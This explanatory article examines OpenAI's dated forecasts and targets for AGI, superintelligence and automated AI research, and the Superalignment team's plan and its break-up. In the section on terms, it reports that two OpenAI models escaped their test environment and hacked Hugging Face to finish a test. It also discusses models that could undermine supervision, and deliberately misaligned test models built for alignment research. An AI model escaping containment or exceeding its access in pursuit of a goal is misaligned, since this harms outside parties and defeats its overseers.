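# OpenAI's dated predictions and targets for superintelligence and automated AI research

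## OpenAI's aims, terms and kinds of dated statement

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Since 2023, the company and its leaders have given dates for the arrival of AI much smarter than humans, and for solving the safety problems such AI would bring. In a livestream on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) added two targets for its own laboratory, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and the researcher would be able to deliver larger research projects on its own. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI declared the first target met by its own measurements and repeated the second.

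In February 2023 OpenAI also wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The company also plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it is unclear whether it can do that and still deliver a gradual transition.

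### The company and the people who speak for it

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. *Our structure* describes the company's October 2025 restructuring, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Such a company must advance its stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and appoints its directors. It holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft holds about 27%, and current and former employees and investors own the rest.

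The new structure makes it easier for OpenAI to raise the large amount of capital it needs. In the livestream, its chief executive put its commitments to data centres and chips at about $1.4 trillion. The deal also gave the definition of AGI commercial consequences. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel verifies. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the change, board chair Taylor (2025) took AGI's arrival for granted, writing that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

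Four people made most of the dated statements. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. The other two, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to keep very advanced AI under control. Sutskever, a co-founder, was chief scientist before Pachocki, and Leike was then head of alignment. Both later left and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*.

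### Terms

In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could replace accountants, programmers and radiologists, with little supervision and better results, would be a serious candidate, whereas a program that beats every chess player would fall far short. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", in its February 2023 post, which leaves out both work and autonomy. By October 2025, Altman was calling the term "hugely overloaded".

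*Superintelligence* is AI much smarter than humans, but OpenAI's definitions differ in ways that matter. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever said they chose the word over AGI to stress "a much higher capability level". In the 2025 livestream, Pachocki used it to mean systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes". A system that outdid every living mathematician, programmer and biologist but could not run a small business might well meet Pachocki's definition, though Leike and Sutskever could reasonably have said it fell short of theirs. Another OpenAI statement from 2023, as quoted in beecom.pages.dev's *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*, describes AI that exceeds expert skill in most domains and produces as much as one of today's largest corporations.

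*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, separates goal alignment (whether the AI tries to accomplish its assigned goal) from value alignment (whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict). An incident in July 2026 shows how an AI can have the first without the second. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) recounted that during a test, two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of material for completing the test. The models were pursuing their assigned goal, but in a way nobody at OpenAI wanted.

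People often confuse two further terms. A *timeline* is how long it will be until AI reaches a given level. In October 2025, OpenAI's timeline to an automated AI researcher was 29 months. *Takeoff* is how fast AI then improves from roughly human level to far beyond it. If OpenAI has its automated researcher in March 2028, takeoff would be fast if superintelligence followed that summer and slow if it followed in 2040. So a short timeline does not rule out a slow takeoff. In its February 2023 post, OpenAI called a slower takeoff "easier to make safe", but expected the last stages to go quickly.

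The main reason to fear a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model finds a cheaper way to train models, its developers use the method to train a successor, and the successor finds a further improvement. RSI comes in degrees. A system that fixes bugs in training code speeds up this loop a little, even while people choose every experiment. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, and that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

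*Iterative deployment* is OpenAI's name for releasing successively more capable systems, so that developers and society can learn from each before the next arrives. For example, people had ChatGPT for some months before OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that the company was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things the company has figured out.

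*Internal use* is running an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) to troubleshoot their experiments. An automated AI researcher could do most of its work this way. This is a problem for iterative deployment, because the public gets no experience of a system it never uses. OpenAI can publish figures about such work, as it did in September 2026, but reading about a system gives people less experience of it than using it does.

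### Three kinds of dated statement

The statements "Superintelligence could arrive this decade", "we expect small discoveries in 2026" and "our goal is an automated researcher by March 2028" all pair an event with a date, but they commit the speaker to very different things.

The first is a possibility statement, which is hard to refute. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, Leike and Sutskever can still say, correctly, that "could" never meant "will". To show that they were wrong, a critic would need evidence that, as of 2023, superintelligence had no serious chance of arriving in time, such as a known obstacle that nobody could have removed soon enough. A long run of failures would be stronger evidence than a single one, because someone who keeps naming things that could happen by a certain date, and sees none of them happen, probably overestimates what is possible.

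A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects. If the event doesn't happen, that counts directly against the forecast, and more so the more confident the speaker sounded. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contains two forecasts. The company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". If there had been no small discoveries in 2026, that would have counted against the first forecast. The second is less definite than it looks, because "and beyond" sets no end date.

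A target is a date by which OpenAI aims to build or solve something. A company can honestly set a target it has a one-in-three chance of meeting, so a miss shows that the plan failed, but not that anyone misjudged the future. How much a miss matters depends on what the company fixed in advance. The Superalignment announcement is a fairly good model. Leike and Sutskever gave a deadline (four years), a budget (20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured) and a standard of success, which included evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Outsiders can check all three. A declared success deserves less credit if the company spells out the standard only after announcing the target, or judges the result itself.

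OpenAI might miss a target, such as the one for March 2028, because the research proved too hard or because it slowed down for safety. Only the first reason would count against its view of what AI can do. The second is plausible, because Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want the world to be able to slow frontier development when needed.

OpenAI sometimes mixes these kinds of statement within an hour. During the October 2025 livestream, Altman called an automated researcher by March 2028 "plausible", which is a statement of possibility. When he turned to data centres, he mentioned the chance that the work Pachocki had described would come to fruition and added "which we think it will", which is a forecast. In the questions at the end, the researcher was described as "our goal". All three statements can be sincere, but if March 2028 passed without an automated researcher,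 only the forecast would be proved wrong.

### Posts, essays and live answers

Where a statement appears also affects what readers can infer from it. OpenAI published two texts on 6 September 2026. As Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, *Research acceleration* carried only the company's name, whereas Pachocki signed *An Alien Mind*. In his essay, Pachocki reports a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The company's post contains no such expectation. Readers who want to hold OpenAI to a statement have a stronger basis in the post, because the company issued it in its own name. The essay is probably better evidence of what a well-placed insider believes, since an institution has more reason to leave out what it might later regret.

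Other texts fall between company statements and personal ones. Altman made his best-known dated prediction, that superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days", in a post on his personal site (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). OpenAI published *Ten years* (2025) on its own site, but Altman signed it and its forecast begins "I believe".

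Live answers deserve the least weight as commitments. When a livestream viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki gave no year; he thought people would look back on these years as the transition period. On a podcast in July 2026, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes very fast. Six weeks later, OpenAI admitted in writing that it did not know how to reach full RSI safely. The wording of live remarks can also be uncertain. One transcript of the livestream has Pachocki saying of the 2026 and 2028 dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", while *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has "completely wrong".

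Journalists have described OpenAI's statements in their own terms. A writer at The Information called the two research dates Pachocki's "very specific prediction". The headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) changed Altman's "plausible" to "will". On a smaller point, Kahn wrote that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting, whereas the company had reported that attendance had fallen at several of these sessions and that one had stopped.

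Ambitious dates help with hiring and raising money, so none of these settings is neutral. The Superalignment announcement was also a job advertisement, and the livestream took place on the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. The dates may still be sincere, but these incentives are a reason to prefer statements specific enough to be proved wrong.

### The main dated statements

| Date | Speaker | Event | Kind | Year implied |
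|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, as quoted by beecom.pages.dev | AI beyond expert skill in most domains | Possibility | By 2033 |
| July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever, for OpenAI | Superintelligence | Possibility | By 2030 |
| July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever, for OpenAI | Core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment solved | Target | 2027 |
| September 2024 | Altman, as reported by Morris | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Possibility | About 2032, if "a few" means three |
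| October 2025 | Pachocki, in the livestream by OpenAI | Superintelligence less than a decade away | Possibility | By 2035 |
| October 2025 | Pachocki and Altman, in the livestream by OpenAI | Automated research intern | Target | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | Pachocki and Altman, in the livestream by OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target | March 2028 |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Very small discoveries by AI, then more significant ones | Forecast | 2026, then 2028 and beyond |
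| December 2025 | Altman, for OpenAI | Superintelligence "almost certain" | Forecast | By 2035 |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | Possibility, attached to a goal | March 2028 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, restated | Target | March 2028 |

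## Public statements giving dates for AGI and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

### The two statements of 2023

On 22 May 2023 Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That is a very weak claim, because "conceivable" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance.

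The three authors used the date mainly to argue that work on regulation should start early. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

"Governance of superintelligence", which OpenAI published in May 2023, says it is conceivable that within ten years AI will exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It is unclear whether this describes superintelligence or AGI. The post defines superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but a system that beats experts in most domains sounds a lot like AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it. The comparison with a corporation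 sets a higher bar, since no single expert does the work of a hundred thousand people, but many copies of an AGI running in parallel might meet it. Anyone who scores this prediction in 2033 will have to decide whether those copies count as superintelligence.

Six weeks later, Leike and Sutskever gave an earlier date for what looks like a harder achievement. In OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment team, they wrote that superintelligence, which they stressed was well above AGI, "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". They explained in a footnote that they had "a lot of uncertainty" about the speed of progress and had therefore chosen to prepare for the more difficult case. The earlier date thus doesn't show that they expected superintelligence that soon, or that OpenAI had seen something startling in June.

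### What "a few thousand days" comes to

The best-known date is from Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added in the same sentence, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". He gave a date by which superintelligence was possible, but his confident forecast that it would come had no date. Fox Business quoted the whole sentence but left both hedges out of its headline, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*.

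"A few" has no exact value, but it is easy to work out where each reading leads.

| Days from 23 September 2024 | Date reached | Within a decade ending in 2029? | Within a decade ending in 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | No, 11 weeks late | Yes |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 | No | No |

The table has two columns for the decade because some people count it as ending in 2029 and others in 2030. To arrive "this decade", superintelligence would have to come within 1,925 days of Altman's essay by the first count, or within 2,290 by the second. Most people who say "a few" mean at least three, so Altman's date of "a few thousand days" fell about two years or more after the one Leike and Sutskever had given the summer before.

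The two statements are compatible, since someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by the end of 2032 could sincerely make both. But unless Altman meant 2,000 days, the essay gave a later date than the earlier statement, so readers were wrong to take it as a sign that OpenAI's dates were getting closer.

Wheeler (2024) pointed out in an opinion piece that October that OpenAI had introduced GPT-1, its first large language model, about two thousand days earlier (the exact figure is a little over 2,300). GPT-1 struggled to write a coherent page, and by the autumn of 2024 its successors could pass professional exams. The shortest reading of Altman's phrase allows roughly the same amount of time again. By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed since Altman's statement.

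### Knowing how to build AGI

In December 2024, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter "much less", the technology journalist Alex Heath reported. Altman expected the world to go on in mostly the same way afterwards, with "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence.

In February 2023 OpenAI had worried about a sudden transition to a world with AGI, but its chief executive now expected AGI to arrive without much disturbance and many of the dangers to come later. Altman developed the idea in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. If he is right, society has more time than an early AGI date suggests. But AGI dates also become less informative, because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether AGI had arrived if the world stayed mostly the same.

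A month after the summit, Altman wrote in the post *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site on AI, lists this claim with his statement that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence. He gave no year for AGI. His claim suggests that the remaining work is mostly engineering and money, but that work could still take years. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that AGI was basically a solved problem. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who run rival AI companies, did give a date, saying AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026. A survey of 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of that at 10% by 2027.

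In 2026, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". He went back on this a few days later, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, calling it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though not a big one. This is hard to reconcile with his January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, because a company that needs a lot of breakthroughs doesn't yet know how, at least not in the way an engineer knows how to build a bridge. Either Altman was overconfident in January 2025, or he had since come to mean something harder by AGI.

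### Scoring the forecast about agents in 2025

*Reflections* also predicted, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025, a date now past, and "materially change the output of companies". Longterm Wiki's summary changed "may" to "will" and added that the agents would work autonomously for days at a time.

The first part came true during 2025, when programmers began handing whole tasks to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than asking a chatbot for a few lines at a time. An agent that takes a bug report, finds the fault, fixes it and runs the tests is doing part of a programmer's job.

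The part about output is harder to score because Altman never said how large a change would be material, or at how many companies. A software firm whose programmers finished twice as many projects would surely count, but a firm that only used an agent to tidy meeting notes would not. Some software firms may well have changed that much in 2025, but there was little sign of a material change across business as a whole.

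In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time by one agent) for every human workday. That is one unusually favourable workplace, full of people who build agents, and the figure measures how long agents ran rather than how much they got done. Sales are broader evidence. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story on OpenAI, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, and credited Claude Code with winning developers and businesses for Anthropic. Businesses probably wouldn't keep spending that much if they got nothing useful in return.

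Altman was right about the direction of the change and perhaps a year early about its size, though a rival did the most to prove him right. In the same TIME story, Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in its products and in pretraining research (the first and largest stage of training a model). The growth of ChatGPT had led the company to neglect programmers and business customers, the people most likely to use agents.

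### From 2030 to 2035 and back to 2028

In September 2025 Altman gave the German newspaper Die Welt a date that sounded much firmer. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, and would be "very surprised" if they didn't exist by then. This is a confident forecast, since someone who would be very surprised by a failure presumably gives success at least a 90% chance.

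The event Altman forecast is much easier to achieve than superintelligence. Chess programs have long done something that no person can do. Perhaps Altman meant intellectual work at which the best people had tried and failed, but even that happened within a year or so, when an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. When OpenAI wrote about the solution, its researchers still set the priorities and judged the results. The forecast therefore came true about four years early, without anything that Leike and Sutskever would have called superintelligence.

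In June 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Altman expected AI to overtake people altogether by that year, and that his rivals expected this even sooner.

During the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki called it "possible" that systems based on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, were "less than a decade away from superintelligence", as quoted by Bellan. That would mean superintelligence before October 2035. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that when a viewer asked about the date of AGI, Altman talked about the automated research intern and researcher instead. This was in one way an improvement, because people can test an automated researcher by giving it a project, but they may never agree on whether a chatbot is generally intelligent.

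Altman used his strongest wording two months later, on OpenAI's tenth anniversary, when he wrote: "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence". He expected the people of 2035 to be capable of things hard to imagine now, but thought daily life would in some sense "change very little". These expectations are odd together if superintelligence means a machine that could do the work of a large corporation. They make more sense if Altman had come to expect people to adapt easily even to superintelligence, as with AGI.

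Altman then gave a much earlier date, the end of 2028, for a different milestone. In India in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026), he suggested that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by then. It is unclear how anyone would measure this. If capacity means the total amount of thinking, a billion copies of a mediocre system might be enough, so the prediction might be quite likely to come true and have little to do with superintelligence. If it means the ability to solve the hardest problems, the number of copies matters far less, just as a thousand average chess players voting on each move would still lose to a grandmaster.

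That week Altman also said AGI felt "pretty close at this point". Fortune (2026) reported that on the July podcast where he declared that the singularity had begun, he recalled that he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch ten years earlier without expecting to see it themselves.

### AGI by the end of 2026

Altman gave his nearest date for AGI in August 2026, in an interview with Heath for TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026). According to the summary of the interview in Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI "achieved internally" by December 2026. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, said it normally avoided such dates because they were "ill defined and unaccountable".

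That criticism fits this one because the system would be inside OpenAI, where few outsiders could test it, and Altman would help decide what to call it. ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), a Russian translation of the TIME article, included the company's claim to be 80% of the way to AGI. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the remaining 20% consists of, which could be a few months of routine work or the hardest problem of all. Altman described OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, to visitors as a step towards AGI because he thought it would be the first to invent something truly new.

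Eight days after the article appeared, OpenAI released Astra, and Brockman went further than his chief executive. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. "I think it might be about this model", he told reporters. When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term, so OpenAI lost nothing by using it as one.

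Brockman was no more exact in a longer interview with the analyst Ben Thompson. According to 卜's Chinese report of the conversation, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, he said that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross most people's threshold for AGI. If OpenAI's president can't tell which of the three crosses it, even with one already in use, the threshold is too vague for a date to mean much.

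OpenAI's leaders may also have disagreed with each other. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes Altman calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast a few days before the launch. A bot writes the blog, so the quotation is weak evidence, but it would fit Altman's complaint in 2025 that the word was overloaded.

Brockman said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. If nothing in the contract now depends on the term, the independent panel may have nothing left to verify, and outsiders may have lost the only formal check on how OpenAI uses it. Altman's deadline for AGI is 31 December 2026. He can meet it by calling an internal model AGI, and sceptics will have no agreed test to show that he is wrong.

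### Whether the dates moved

The years (2033, 2030, 2032, 2030, 2035, 2028, 2026) can't be read as a trend because they refer to such different events. The statements from May 2023 and December 2025 are the most comparable. Altman signed both and both cover ten years, although he defined superintelligence only in the first.

In 2023 he thought it conceivable that AI would reach the described level within ten years, and in 2025 he was almost certain that OpenAI would build superintelligence within ten years. The end of the period moved from 2033 to 2035 only because he made the second statement two years later. His much greater confidence matters more than the later end date, because someone who is almost certain that an event will happen within ten years usually expects it well before the tenth.

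The statement that appears to allow the most time is still compatible with quite a short timeline, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that "almost certain" within ten years means a 95% chance, and that the chance of success is the same in every year until it happens. The yearly chance *p* must then satisfy (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* is about 26%. At that rate, superintelligence would become more likely than not after about 2.3 years, in the spring of 2028. The yearly chance is probably not constant. If it starts low and rises as research advances, the 50% point comes later, perhaps in the early 2030s.

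The 2030 date, by contrast, stayed the same. Leike and Sutskever gave it in 2023, Altman gave it in 2025 and Fortune was still reporting it in 2026, so the time remaining fell from over seven years to under five. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because a forecast with a fixed date can eventually be checked, unlike one that always puts the event ten years away. But Altman's version was far easier to satisfy than Leike and Sutskever's, which weakens this point.

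The predicted date for AGI moved closer while the term lost much of its meaning. Altman once described AGI as a "magic intelligence in the sky", as Futurism recalled. By 2026 he and Brockman had both used the word "spiritual", and neither gave a test that a model could fail. Some of the progress toward AGI was real, because the models of 2026 could do far more than those of 2023. But a company can also reach AGI sooner by lowering the standard for it, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's statements how much of the change came from each.

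Altman's dates also allow for either a gradual or a fast transition from AGI to superintelligence. If OpenAI has AGI in December 2026 and superintelligence in 2035, people will have about nine years to adjust, which fits the "long continuation" Altman described at DealBook. If superintelligence comes in 2030 instead, they will have three or four years, about the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2026.

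### Do the dates serve fundraising?

Critics attribute these predictions to OpenAI's need for enormous sums of money, arguing that investors will pay more for a company that is close to building superintelligence. Jankowski (2024), in *The Intelligence Age is the next round's pitch*, called Altman's essay "a sales pitch for the next $100B raise". On 2 October 2024, nine days after Altman's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Futurism made a similar point about *Reflections*, arguing that Altman's claims suited a company whose business case was that it could build economically valuable AI if it had more money and computing power.

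The October 2025 dates continued the pattern, coming on the day of the restructuring. Fortune reported that by June 2026 the company was taking steps towards selling shares to the public, though Altman had once said he was "0%" excited about running a public company. In August, *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, linked that plan to the AGI date. It argued that Altman had to play the AGI card before a listing the following year, or OpenAI would come to the market behind a profitable rival worth twice as much. A month later, Altman told CNBC that he had no timeline for an offering (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

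The timing alone is weak evidence that these statements were meant to attract investors. OpenAI has been raising money, or preparing to, for most of its recent history, so almost anything Altman says will fall close to a deal. Some of the statements also seem poorly suited to that purpose. In May 2023 he and his co-authors asked for an authority with the power to inspect and restrict companies like their own, and a promise about 2035 is of little use to an investor who hopes to sell shares in 2027.

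A speaker's motive for making a prediction reduces how much others can learn from hearing it, but doesn't make it false. A surgeon who profits from an operation may still be right that the patient needs it. Suppose, for illustration, that Altman would announce a near date with 90% probability if he had good evidence for it, and with 80% probability if he didn't. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the evidence was good should raise that to only about 53% after hearing the announcement. The effect is similar whenever a speaker has strong reasons to say the same thing in either case. If OpenAI published its evidence, readers could judge it directly, and Altman's motives would matter much less.

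When Altman announced the research targets in October 2025, he said that OpenAI might fail completely to meet them, but that the possible effects were large enough for openness to be in the public interest. In India he warned that the world was not prepared. In an interview reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Earlier that month he had told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that developers might have to time releases around progress in safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

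If Altman privately expected superintelligence within ten years, keeping quiet to avoid looking self-interested would have left governments and workers worse off. That is a reason to give them a forecast they can use. His estimate of "a few thousand days" could end in March 2030 or in June 2038, so a minister deciding whether to reform unemployment insurance before the next election learns very little from it. Altman could have said what a system must do to count as superintelligence and how likely he thought it was by 2030 and by 2035. Investors would have learned as much as the minister, and both could have held him to that forecast.

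## The 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. It also gave the team a budget and a test of success. By 5 December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had passed.

### What OpenAI promised

The goal covered only the technical problem of making a superintelligent system reliably do what its owners intended. Owners with bad intentions could still use such a system to do great harm, and people would still disagree about what it ought to do. Leike and Sutskever left misuse and economic disruption to others at OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, noted in its newsletter that month that people's intentions conflict, so making AI safe would involve compromise. It also warned that alignment might need constant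 attention and might never be solved conclusively.

The test of success was convincing the machine learning and safety community. That test is demanding because some members think the whole approach is misguided, and vague because nobody speaks for the community and its members would probably never all agree.

Leike and Sutskever admitted they might fail, and hoped that if they did, their findings would help others plan. But Leike also came close to a forecast that summer, when he told an interviewer he thought the approach was pretty likely to work. If July 2027 passes without a solution, that will count against his judgement as well as the plan, though he could fairly reply that his estimate had assumed he would have a team and a budget.

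### Why they aimed at superintelligence

The usual way to train a chatbot to behave well depends on people being able to judge its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters can spot a rude reply or a wrong date, but few could find one subtle flaw in a 300-page proof, or notice that a sensible-looking business plan would leave the AI in control of the company's bank accounts.

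A method that worked for AGI might therefore fail soon afterwards, when failure would be most dangerous, so Leike and Sutskever prepared for the harder case. They also listed assumptions that might stop holding as models improved. For instance, the models of 2023 couldn't detect and undermine human supervision during training, but later ones might.

### The method

OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and let it do most of the alignment work, so that people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Leike said in his interview that people only need to align the next generation of models, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. If they can do that, an AI as capable as they are can do the same for the generation after, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, people must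 trust the newest system enough to rely on its research.

To build a first automated researcher it could trust, the team needed a training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge. Its main idea was to have AI systems help people judge them, an approach called scalable oversight. Someone reviewing 5,000 lines of code may miss a back door, but can confirm that it exists if an AI assistant points to the right line. The team also wanted to understand generalization, meaning how training on tasks that people can check affects a model's behaviour on tasks they can't.

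The next step was to validate the trained model. The team planned to automate the search for situations in which the model misbehaves. It would also automate the search for problems in the model's internal workings, because a model might behave well in every test and badly later. Finally, the team would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its techniques detected the worst ones.

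People want the automated researcher because they don't know how to make very capable AI trustworthy, but they can only use its results if it is already trustworthy. Leike accepted that such a system could nudge people towards safety techniques that don't work. He answered that people find it easier to evaluate research than to produce it, just as a shopper can pick a good smartphone without being able to build one. Shoppers can do this because they soon notice when a phone is bad, but people might discover a flaw in an argument that a superintelligent system is safe only after they had relied on it.

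### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, five months after the announcement. People who supervise a superintelligence will be less capable than the system they supervise, and nobody could test that situation yet. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) tested a smaller version, with one AI model supervising a more capable one. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers.

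A pupil that simply imitated its teacher would repeat the teacher's mistakes and end up no better. The researchers measured how much better it did as a share of the possible improvement:

share recovered = (pupil's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the pupil gets 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 90%, the pupil has recovered half the gap.

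The researchers tried this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. With the smallest teacher and the largest pupil, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on the language tasks. When the researchers changed the training to let the pupil keep its confident answers even if they differed from the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80%. With this change, a GPT-2-level teacher could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting people's preferences. This was the most worrying result in the paper, because companies use this kind of prediction to train chatbots to behave well.

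Burns and colleagues also described two ways their experiment might be easier than the real problem. A superintelligent model might be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so learn to reproduce them. And GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, so the weak labels may only have had to draw out abilities it already had. No such writing exists for tasks that no person can do. The paper made a good start on one part of the first step, and the team had three and a half years left to meet its goal.

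### The missing computing power and the end of the team

The team lasted about ten and a half months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his own on 17 May. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. By August, according to Fortune (2024), Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI, bringing the number of departures among the December paper's authors to at least five.

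Leike gave his reasons in a series of public posts. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made its research increasingly hard. He also urged OpenAI's staff to act with the gravity their work deserved, and said he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman 2024).

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Most of them thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, staff rebelled and Altman returned. One said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were anonymous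 and some may have had grievances, but Leike had made the central complaint under his own name.

Tech Brew reported that a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

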